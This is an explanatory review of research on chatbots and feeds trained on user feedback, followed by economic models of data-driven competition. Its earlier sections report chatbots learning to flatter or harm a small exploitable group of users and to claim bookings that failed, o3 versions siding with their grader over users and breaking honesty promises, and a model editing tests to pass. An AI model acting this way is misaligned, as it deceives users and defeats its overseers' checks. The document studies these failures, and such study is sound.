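A small group can have this effect because a chatbot can give different answers to different people. Suppose 98% of users rate sensible advice 8 and encouragement 3, and the other 2% do the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice earns an average rating of 7.9, and giving everyone encouragement earns 3.1. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart can earn 8.0 by giving each group the answer it prefers. The company would see average satisfaction rise by only 0.1 and might never notice the harm.

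The chatbot could tell users apart by notes about their character, such as a tendency to trust its advice. It learned the pattern even faster in a version where half the users rewarded harmful answers and the notes differed only in that those users liked red and the others liked blue. It made more mistakes when the opening messages were identical and it had to tell users apart during the conversation. In that case, it gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded them and in 20% of conversations with users who didn't, so the harm spread to people whose own feedback would have discouraged it.

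Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change, and with 2% of users they showed no difference from the original model. The team also tried adding safety examples to the training data and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. These measures only partly worked, and some made the remaining problem harder to spot.

### Newer models and a real training run

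Llama-3-8B is far behind current models, so the details of its behaviour are weak evidence about today's products. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models at three sizes, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In the flattery experiment described earlier, Biddulph and Carroll adapted the first setting to a newer Qwen model in 2026 and got a similar result. Half of their users rewarded flattery, so they didn't repeat the 2% test. The two studies show that the effect isn't limited to one model, but they aren't independent evidence about real users, because Carroll worked on both and both rewarded agreement by design.

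*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses evidence from a commercial model's training to test whether reinforcement learning makes a model follow whatever it believes its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. The grader normally rewards what the developer wants, so a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developer wants. The researchers separated the two motives by changing what the model believed.

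They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. For the other, they reversed the preferences. The measure was the difference

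R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

where R is the share of programs with mostly double quotation marks. If a copy uses them 70% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, the difference is 30 points in the grader's favour. Describing both preferences matters. A model that knows only the grader's taste might assume that users share it, and follow it in order to help them.

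Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the difference changed comparatively little during training. The model had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to any stated preference.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

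| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the preferences were reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before the extra training, so the large gap appeared mainly because that version became honest once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test about falsifying records had the same pattern.

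The team also examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained it on coding tasks. On one choice of coding style, its average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The grader was also an automatic program, so the study doesn't measure the effect of training on users' reactions. If a company uses those reactions as the reward, its users become the grader, and a model with this tendency would aim for whatever makes them react well. The 2% experiment suggests why that can differ from what helps them.

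### Are the simulated users realistic?

The main objection to Williams and colleagues' experiment is that they made their simulated users easy to exploit. They instructed the users to reward harmful answers, and the chatbot then learned to give such answers. Their booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting, taking the risk reliably led to a good experience and higher ratings.

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They add that the 2% result makes the realism of the average user less important, since it is enough for a few real users to reward bad answers, perhaps because they like being agreed with, can't see an error or don't yet know the consequences. They also cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made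 a model better at misleading real people about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues argue that users should be easier to exploit than annotators, because a chatbot may have a lot of information about a user but usually has none about its annotators.

This reply is convincing about what is possible. It was not obvious that simple training would overcome a model's safety training within a few rounds, or that it would pick out such a small group. The reply is weaker on how likely this is in a real product. The team tested the 2% case in only one setting, with users who behaved consistently and whose profiles usually identified them, and the program could rate every conversation. Real users' ratings are noisier and scarcer, which would make a small group harder to find.

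Language models are generally imperfect stand-ins for real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, who played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start and seldom objected when the AI agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. Their ratings were also too generous. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and judgement, the best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. The people were also following a script, so the gap between simulated users and customers with real money at stake may be larger.

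*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing. Combining simulators with different strengths could narrow it somewhat.

Flaws in simulated users affect what a chatbot learns. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the AI judges that supplied the reward. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a user. The other was the same model after further training on what real people had written in WildChat. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the instructed model to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which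 is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat model to the untrained one 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points.

Both scored higher on an automated benchmark, at 55% and 68%. A larger role-playing model didn't produce a clearly better assistant, but a larger simulator trained on real messages did, with a win rate of 75%. Data from real users can therefore be valuable even if a company uses it only to build better simulators and never trains the assistant on it directly.

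A simulator trained on real messages can still be unrealistic in some settings. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate chatbot users, scored 62 on the index, lower than most of the general-purpose models in the main results. Training on casual chats may prepare a model poorly for playing an airline customer. A simulator can also resemble people on average without being useful for training other models.

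Williams and colleagues used role-playing simulators, and Suh and colleagues found that simulators of this kind gave no measurable benefit with real people. The harmful habits learned in simulation might transfer to real people just as poorly. The simulations could also understate the harm, because real people have weaknesses that nobody thought to write into a simulated user.

The simulation leaves out an obvious correction, at least for the false booking claims. Each conversation lasted two turns, so no simulated traveller could later discover that they had no ticket. A real traveller would complain, but probably days later and in a new conversation, and the company would have to connect the complaint with the original answer before training could penalise that answer.

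## Incidents and audits of deployed systems

Evidence about deployed systems comes mainly from companies' accounts of releases that went wrong and from outside audits that record or rearrange what users see. The most detailed company account covers the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says it normally uses such ratings to shape its models, so the update probably increased their influence rather than introducing them.

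The new ChatGPT model praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Results from automated tests of the model's behaviour and from the A/B test had generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but no test before release measured it. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered malicious use. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and decided to launch the model.

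The A/B test was a weak check on this change because, along with choices between two answers and patterns of use, it tracked the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used. Meta similarly trained a chatbot on hearts and then counted hearts to evaluate it.

After the release, OpenAI watched early usage and users' feedback for two days, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old model on Monday, 28 April. Users' reactions therefore helped expose the fault, though they had probably also helped cause it. This is possibly because a written complaint can describe what is wrong, while an average rating can rise even when some people object strongly.

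### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI first said, on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it said, more specifically, that the changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings reward gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up a share w of the total, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.2w. The candid answer scores higher when w is below 40%. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main reward's scores have not changed.

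OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it says each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose candid answers start 0.2 ahead of flattering ones, and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.08. Any two changes leave candid answers ahead by 0.04, but all three put flattering answers ahead by 0.04. In this example, removing any one change would have prevented the failure, so there is no single correct way to say how much of it the ratings caused.

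OpenAI's two accounts do not report a comparison of versions trained identically except for the ratings reward, which would measure what the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so in general. Meta's hearts experiment is better evidence about causation because its versions differed only in the weight given to users' reactions. That a large company's normal checks can miss the problem is better supported by the GPT-4o case.

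OpenAI still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to let problems of personality or honesty block a release even when the A/B test looks good, and to try some new models on volunteers first. Users would be able to choose among several default personalities. These promises don't specify how much a thumbs-up counts in training. The Meta team behind Instagram's AI characters has been more restrictive and doesn't use ratings as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

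### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media feeds allow a closer comparison, because researchers can ask people about the posts a platform chose for them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This baseline matters because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets even without Twitter's ranking.

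Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations (SD) of the recent tweets' results. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
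| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 SD each), and they left readers with a worse opinion of the other side (0.17 SD). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranking increased time spent on the site, which the company counted as success. The ranking chose political tweets that people said they wanted less, but across all tweets people slightly preferred its choices and felt a little happier reading them, so engagement does contain some information about what people want.

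Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets by the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible answers (yes, no and indifferent). When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without a rise in tweets from the reader's own side. A real platform would have a much larger pool of posts, but it would also have to predict people's answers to posts they had never rated.

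A later audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feed with people's general values. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, who reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. A language model identified the values that posts expressed. The researchers then compared the two orders with a rank correlation, which is 1 if they match, −1 if they are reversed and 0 if they are unrelated.

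Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted among those posts correlated at −0.15 with people's own values. The mismatch was concentrated among Democrats (−0.23), while Republicans showed almost no relationship (−0.04). A repeat of the study found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. Both groups believed the ranking suited them better than it did, so many people may never complain about a mismatch.

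### Experiments that change the feed

An audit can show which posts a ranking promotes, but measuring the ranking's effect on people takes an experiment. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users to stay on either the ranked feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026). Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on the social network Bluesky, led by William Brady, in which the researchers built the competing feeds themselves.

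Other teams used browser extensions to rearrange the platforms' own feeds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) raised or lowered posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings meant to make feeds more constructive. Both teams measured feelings towards political parties in degrees, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

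| Study | Participants | Change to the feed | Effect on people or content | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X, about 7 weeks | From chronological to ranked | Political opinions 0.12 SD more conservative | +0.14 SD |
| Northwestern University | 2,000 on Bluesky, 8 weeks | Ranked by engagement instead of time | Moral outrage and political content up about 37% before the 2024 election and nearly 80% after it | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
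| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X, one week after a three-day baseline | Hostile political posts moved down | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X, up to six months | Five constructive rankings, averaged | Gap in feelings between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller; reported experience 0.038 SD worse | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 |

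In Gauthier and colleagues' study of X, people's opinions changed only when they switched the ranked feed on. Switching it off had no significant effect on people who already used it. The researchers think this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in the chronological feed. A company that tests its ranking by turning it off for existing users could therefore miss effects that had already happened. The difference might also reflect who was in each group, since only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which isn't X's default. A change of opinion isn't a harm in itself, and neither switch affected hostility between the parties or people's satisfaction with life.

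In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the 95% interval for the increase in warmth was 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small. When the team added hostile posts to people's feeds instead, feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in a survey the day after the experiment ended.

It is unclear whether a calmer feed reduces engagement. The 2024 version of Piccardi and colleagues' paper found no significant loss, but people with the calmer feed liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The study was too small to rule out a real drop of that size, about a sixth, which would matter to a platform. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version later published in *Science*, reports that people with calmer feeds spent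 slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

In their larger experiment, Stray and colleagues found small losses on Facebook and Reddit and a small gain on X. They conclude that platforms don't always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. That seems right for X on desktop computers, but the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. They tested ten main outcomes, and if these were independent, chance alone would make at least one look significant about 40% of the time. The reduction in polarisation was only just statistically significant, but it is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues found a change of similar size.

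On average, people reported a slightly worse experience, mostly because of the rankings that inserted news or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes. A ranking that promoted compassionate and thoughtful posts and demoted insults and outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD without clearly making the experience worse. After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky more with a feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters than with the engagement-based feed. But the researchers built that engagement-based feed themselves to imitate commercial ones, and it may have been less enjoyable than one that a large company has tuned for years.

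### Fast reactions and frequent responders

With both chatbots and social media, companies learn first from users' immediate reactions. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a job can rate an encouraging answer within seconds, but may need months to find out whether it was good advice. A reader can reply to an infuriating post at once, but their opinion of political opponents may worsen over hundreds of posts without ever appearing in the logs as a complaint.

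Users who give more feedback have more influence on the training data. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's users enjoy flattery and rate 10% of its answers, while the other 900 prefer candour and rate 1%. If everyone gets ten answers, the first group leaves 100 ratings and the second leaves 90, so a tenth of the users supply more than half of the feedback. The company could give each user's ratings equal total weight, but the data would still leave out people who never rate anything.

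Engagement on X is just as unevenly spread across users. Epstein and colleagues recorded what 1,023 people viewed over 24 hours, and the 961 likes, reposts and replies they could analyse came from 149 of them. Replies made up only 6.8% of this engagement, but in 2023 Twitter gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. If every other action counted the same as a like, replies would supply about two thirds of the total weight (6.8 × 27 = 184, compared with 93 for everything else).

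Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had almost no relationship with Republicans' values (0.06) and a slightly negative one with Democrats' (−0.07). Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they disagree with, and that the ranking treats those replies as interest and shows them more such posts. This would explain the mismatch in the feed, but they haven't tested it by changing the weight on replies, which a platform could easily do without surveying anyone.

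### Surveys and slower measures

Asking people what they want also has problems. Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, because people may say what sounds respectable or what they think the researcher hopes to hear, and then act differently. People can also be wrong about their own experience, like the programmers who thought Cursor had sped them up when it had slowed them down. General values are an especially poor guide to what someone wants in a feed, since a person who cares deeply about tradition may open X to read about football. In Milli and colleagues' re-ranking, people's honest answers would have given them fewer posts from political opponents, which may suit each reader but be bad for public debate.

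Platforms can combine the two kinds of evidence. They can show a short survey under a small share of posts, train a model to predict the answers, and add the prediction to the ranking formula. In the earlier example of a video app, the prank scored 0.36 and the bicycle repair video 0.33. Suppose the model predicts that 20% of viewers would call the prank worth their time and 60% would say the same of the repair video. If the prediction has a weight of 0.5, the scores become 0.46 and 0.63, and the repair video ranks above the prank.

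Many platforms already do something like this. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using surveys in ranking can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. This is testimony from people who have seen the internal tests, but it doesn't show how large the improvement is. Surveys still play a minor part in ranking, partly because people answer so few of them that predicted survey answers are much less reliable than predicted clicks.

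Retention is the most common long-term measure, and it can show problems that engagement metrics miss. In Chai's early tests, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. But people also return out of habit or because their friends are there, and retention data doesn't distinguish users who have become dependent on a flattering chatbot from users who are very satisfied with it.

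Testing whether a change improves retention is slow and needs many users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in monthly retention from 50% to 51%, a company would need to follow about 39,000 people in each group for a month. Even a month may be too short. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, while Meta's tests of its AI characters lasted seven days.

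A company could instead ask a random sample of users weeks later whether the advice they received had worked. People's memories would be imperfect and many wouldn't reply, but the company would at least choose whom to ask, and users would have had time to see the consequences.

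## Economic models of learning from customer data

A firm that improves its product with customers' data still competes with rivals that may charge less or learn faster from fewer customers. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020; later version published in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, 2023) models competition between an incumbent with data and an entrant with less. In the model, winning customers makes it easier to win more, but an entrant with less data can still take the whole market.

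### Two firms and a learning curve

In each period both firms set a price, and every customer buys from the firm that offers more value for the money. The standalone value s is what a product would be worth without any customer data. The learning function f(N) is the value that data adds after N periods of sales. It rises with N until it reaches a ceiling. All customers have the same tastes, so one firm serves everyone in each period.

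Suppose the incumbent's product is worth $13, of which $2 comes from data, and more data would not improve it. The entrant's product is worth $12 now and would be worth $14 after one period with customers. Both products cost the same to supply, and the incumbent can cut its price to that cost. To win the first period, the entrant must charge $1 below cost. In every later period its product is worth $1 more than the incumbent's, so it can charge $1 above cost.

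The entrant's decision depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now. The entrant's later profits are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), and they cover its initial loss of $1 if δ is at least 0.5. With δ = 0.9, the entrant gives up $1 per customer for later profits worth $9. With δ = 0.4, those profits would be worth only $0.67, so the incumbent keeps the market.

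Hagiu and Wright's general condition gives the same answer. The entrant (E) beats the incumbent (I) if

s_E + L_E ≥ s_I + L_I, where L = (1 − δ) · [f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …]

L is a weighted average of what data adds now and in all later periods if the firm keeps winning. L is 2 for the incumbent. For the entrant, data adds 0 in the first period and 2 in each later period, so L is 2δ. The condition becomes 12 + 2δ ≥ 13, or δ ≥ 0.5.

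The firm that creates more total value over time therefore wins, even if it starts with less data, but customers may get none of the gain. With δ = 0.9, the entrant first sells customers a product worth $12 to them for $1 below cost, and later one worth $14 for $1 above cost. Both deals are as good for customers as the incumbent's $13 product at cost, so the entrant keeps all the value its data adds.

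Customers can be worse off when the leader learns, even though its product improves. With δ = 0.4 the entrant fails, but it is willing to charge as much as $0.67 below cost, which limits the incumbent to $0.33 above cost. If the entrant had given up, the incumbent could have charged $1 above cost. As the leader keeps learning, its rival gradually becomes less willing to offer such discounts. Hagiu and Wright expect the gains to be divided less extremely in more realistic markets.

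Some of the assumptions favor the entrant, including that both firms know the learning curves perfectly and that the entrant can finance its early losses. If data had only a 50% chance of raising the product's value to $14, and otherwise added nothing, the entrant would need a discount factor of at least two thirds. Free products are even harder to challenge. If both prices must stay at zero, customers will always choose the incumbent's product, which is worth $13 to them, over the entrant's, which is worth $12, however patient the entrant is.

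### Across-user and within-user learning

In the example, the entrant learns from all its customers together, which Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning. Google Maps improves its traffic predictions with data from many drivers, and a new driver benefits immediately. Each period of sales moves the winner up its learning curve while the loser stays where it is, so the lead grows until the winner reaches the top.

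Within-user learning improves a product for one user by drawing on that user's own history. A smart thermostat that has learned when its owner gets up is worth more to that owner than a new one from another company. This creates a switching cost that grows with use, but it gives the firm no advantage with people who have never used the product. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, gives the example of a chatbot customised for one company, which improves as that company's employees use it but does not improve the service for other customers.

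The condition for winning is the same for both kinds of learning, but the winner usually earns more from across-user learning. With δ = 0.4, the incumbent in the example earns $0.33 per customer per period if learning is across users and $0.20 if it is within users. Customers have a stronger bargaining position with within-user learning because the entrant would learn a customer's preferences by serving them for one period, and the two firms would then compete harder for that customer. The incumbent has to offer a lower price to prevent this. With across-user learning, the entrant learns almost nothing from gaining one customer, so the incumbent doesn't need to lower its price to keep them.

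This result assumes that customers look ahead. If they consider only today's offer, the incumbent earns $0.33 in both cases. People choosing a thermostat or a chatbot probably rarely think about how their choice will affect later prices, so the profit advantage of across-user learning may be small in practice. The advantage of across-user learning with new customers doesn't depend on customers looking ahead.

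### When data creates a network effect

A product has an ordinary network effect if people value it more because others use it, as with a telephone or a marketplace. It has a data network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as others use it, because their data improves it. Across-user learning fits this second definition, but it doesn't by itself give people a reason to choose the product they expect others to choose. If switching is free, a driver can use whichever map app is best today and change tomorrow, without predicting which one other drivers will use.

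Hagiu and Wright show that across-user and within-user learning together can create a coordination problem, even for free products. Suppose two new search engines, A and B, start without data. If everyone uses the same engine for one period, across-user learning makes it worth 2 more to each user. Within-user learning adds another 1 for each user who has used the engine for a period. The discount factor is 0.9.

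If you expect everyone else to choose A, you could try B for one period and then switch to A. You would still benefit from what A had learned from the others, but you would lose 0.9 in value because your personal improvement would arrive a period late. You therefore choose A unless B's standalone value is at least 0.9 higher. If it is only 0.8 higher, B could attract nobody, even though everyone would gain if they all moved to B together.

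The general threshold is

δ × min{value of across-user learning, discounted average value of within-user learning}

Here the two values are 2 and 1, so the threshold is 0.9 × 1. The threshold uses the smaller value because users can avoid the coordination problem by giving up whichever kind of learning matters less to them. If either value is zero, there is no coordination problem.

Customers' expectations about one another can also matter when a product improves while people are using it. Suppose the entrant in the first example learns fast enough to raise its product's value to $14 during its first period. If customers expect one another to join, they value the product at $14 immediately, and the entrant wins whatever the discount factor. If they expect one another to stay with the incumbent, they value the product at $12, and the entrant again needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. Expectations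 matter in a similar way for a product that people buy once and use for years, because its future quality depends on who buys it later.

These effects are probably weaker than ordinary network effects. Hagiu and Wright (2021) point out in *Data-enabled learning* that users seldom notice how other people's data improves a product, so they have less reason to base their choice on what others will do. A firm also has to keep collecting and cleaning the data and improving its algorithms. By contrast, according to Hagiu, the classified-ads site Craigslist had about 50 employees and $660 million in revenue in 2021 because buyers and sellers keep going where the others are.

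### Markets that tip to one firm

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a different model. Two firms offer free services and earn money in proportion to their number of users, for instance from advertising. They take turns investing in quality, and users have different tastes, so both firms could in principle survive. If D is a firm's share of users in the previous period, the cost of raising its quality by x is

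cost = γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

The constant γ measures how hard it is to innovate, and α measures how much user data reduces that cost. With γ = 1 and α = 0.4, raising quality by 0.5 costs 0.175 for a firm with three quarters of the users and 0.275 for a firm with one quarter. The larger firm therefore pays less for the same improvement, attracts more users and increases its cost advantage.

Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that over a long enough period the market tips to one firm from almost any starting point. In one of their simulations, two firms start with equal quality, and the one that invests first ends up with the whole market. More usage leads to better products until then, but once one firm has every user, both stop investing. The leader has nothing to gain from further improvement, and its data only keeps rivals out. The loser would face higher costs and an immediate response from the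 leader if it invested.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, one firm also ends up with every customer, because all customers have the same tastes, but that firm is normally the one that creates the most value. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, an entrant can't use low prices to win users. Even with better technology, it may stay out of the market because it has too little data to compete in its first few periods.

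Whether a follower can catch up with the market leader depends largely on whether quality has an upper limit. In older models of learning by doing, such as an aircraft maker that cuts its costs with each plane, the leader eventually has little left to learn and the follower catches up. Prüfer and Schottmüller assume that quality has no limit and that data makes every further improvement cheaper, but they acknowledge that a follower could catch up if there were a limit. Unlimited improvement is doubtful for a thermostat, which can only get so good at predicting when its owner wants heat, but more plausible for a product whose users keep bringing new tasks.

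Quality that fades without maintenance also works against tipping, since the leader has more to lose. If a share μ of quality survives from one period to the next, Prüfer and Schottmüller can still prove tipping when μ(μ + α/(2γ)) is above 1. With the numbers above, this condition holds if quality fades by less than about 9.5% per period, or less than about 18% if α = 0.8. When quality fades, the leader has to keep investing after it has won, though only a little.

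*Beyond Private or Public* (2025), which models the market for large language models, has a similar threshold. If data network effects are strong enough, small initial differences between firms can grow until one firm dominates.

### What determines the size of the lead

The shape of the learning curve matters as much as the amount of data. If a product gains most of its value from its first few customers' data, a rival can catch up quickly. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, think this is why the early smart-thermostat maker Nest soon faced serious competition from ecobee and Honeywell. If value keeps rising steadily, the firm with more customers stays ahead for longer.

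Technical accuracy can be a misleading measure of the economic value of more customer data. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy after moderate use and need far more use to reach 99.99%, but nobody would trust it with their life at 90%. Most of the economic value therefore comes from the last few percentage points, which depend on handling rare events such as dust storms. Rare cases matter much less for film recommendations.

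Learning can also start slowly, because a firm may need a minimum amount of data before it can improve anything. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2022), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, find that increasing returns dominate in the short run, because data helps firms grow and larger firms generate more data, but that diminishing returns dominate in the long run. In Hagiu and Wright's model, better algorithms can help either the leader or the follower. If neither firm has enough data to start improving, lowering the minimum helps the leader, which is closer to it. If both are already improving and the algorithms let them finish learning with less data, the follower benefits because the leader's advantage ends sooner.

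The rate at which data ages is harder to interpret. Old logs lose value as people's interests change, but the firm with the most users also collects the most new data. Rapid ageing therefore makes a lead easier to lose once customers start leaving, but it doesn't make it easier for a rival to attract the first customers away from the leader.

A rival may not need the leader's customers if it can get the data elsewhere. VAAK, a Tokyo start-up, trained software to spot shoplifters on 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage, but Hagiu and Wright note that other firms can obtain similar footage fairly easily. Speech-recognition programs once had to learn each user's voice, but better algorithms and existing databases have since allowed many companies to offer systems that work for almost anyone. By contrast, TikTok's records of what its users like to watch have no good substitute.

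Rivals can also copy some improvements without the customer data behind them. If a software company moves a button after studying how customers behave, a competitor can see the new design and do the same. A call centre's method for matching difficult calls to experienced staff is harder to copy. Recommendations and chatbot answers are in between, since a rival can observe individual outputs but not the rule that produces them.

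Prüfer and Schottmüller add that data from one market can help a firm take over another. For example, Google had collected many searches about places before it launched Google Maps. But a large archive may lack the data a new product needs. The founder of x.ai, which made an assistant that arranged meetings by email, argued that Google's store of emails and calendars was no threat because it contained no negotiations between a person and an AI agent.

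### Forced and voluntary data sharing

If data protects the leading firm, a government could require that firm to share its data with its competitor. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing removes the cause of tipping, because each firm can then improve for what it would cost a firm that had every user. Both may keep innovating, and more people get a service that suits their tastes, but the firms may also spend money duplicating each other's research. The overall effect can be positive or negative, but in numerical tests the benefits tended to be larger when data mattered a great deal to innovation.

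Hagiu and Wright identify another drawback of data sharing. An entrant that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to offer discounts to gather its own. In the first example with δ = 0.9, if the incumbent must share its data after one period, the entrant no longer needs to sell at a loss. It offers its $12 product at cost, so the incumbent wins the first period by charging $1 above cost for its $13 product. The entrant then receives the data and wins every later period, as it would have without the sharing requirement.

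Compared with no sharing, customers lose $1 each in the first period and gain nothing later. The incumbent gains $1 and the entrant avoids losing $1, so total value rises by $1.

Sharing data helps customers when the entrant is too far behind to offer discounts. If the entrant's product were worth $10 now and $12 with data, it could never beat the incumbent's $13 product, so the entrant wouldn't sell below cost. The incumbent would charge $3 above cost without sharing but only $1 above cost with it, so sharing would save customers $2 in every period. A regulator would therefore need to judge how close the rivals are, because a rule that helps a weak entrant could discourage a strong one. The lost discounts matter less where products are free, because entrants can't offer discounts there anyway.

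A privacy rule that slows every firm's learning from new customers holds back an entrant that still needs the data, but hardly affects an incumbent that has finished learning.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study learning at a company that builds on someone else's model. The company gets better at adapting that model as people use its product, but some of this know-how is useless with a rival's model. When this effect is strong, the model's developer charges a low fee at first to encourage use, because the resulting experience keeps the company from switching. A rule requiring full openness can make switching so attractive that the developer stops trying to keep the company and raises its fee instead, which can reduce total welfare. This problem can disappear if the company's experience carries over to other models.

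Firms might also share data voluntarily. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) models firms whose machines, such as warehouse robots, improve with use. If two firms each deploy 100 robots and pool their data, both learn from 200. At fixed prices, pooling makes the firms better off in total, though each still deploys too few robots at first because it ignores the benefit to the other. If they sell in the same market, pooling also raises both firms' output and lowers the price, which can reduce their profits even when their technology improves. Tong and Manea oppose blanket sharing rules because the effects depend on how long learning continues and how strongly demand responds to price.

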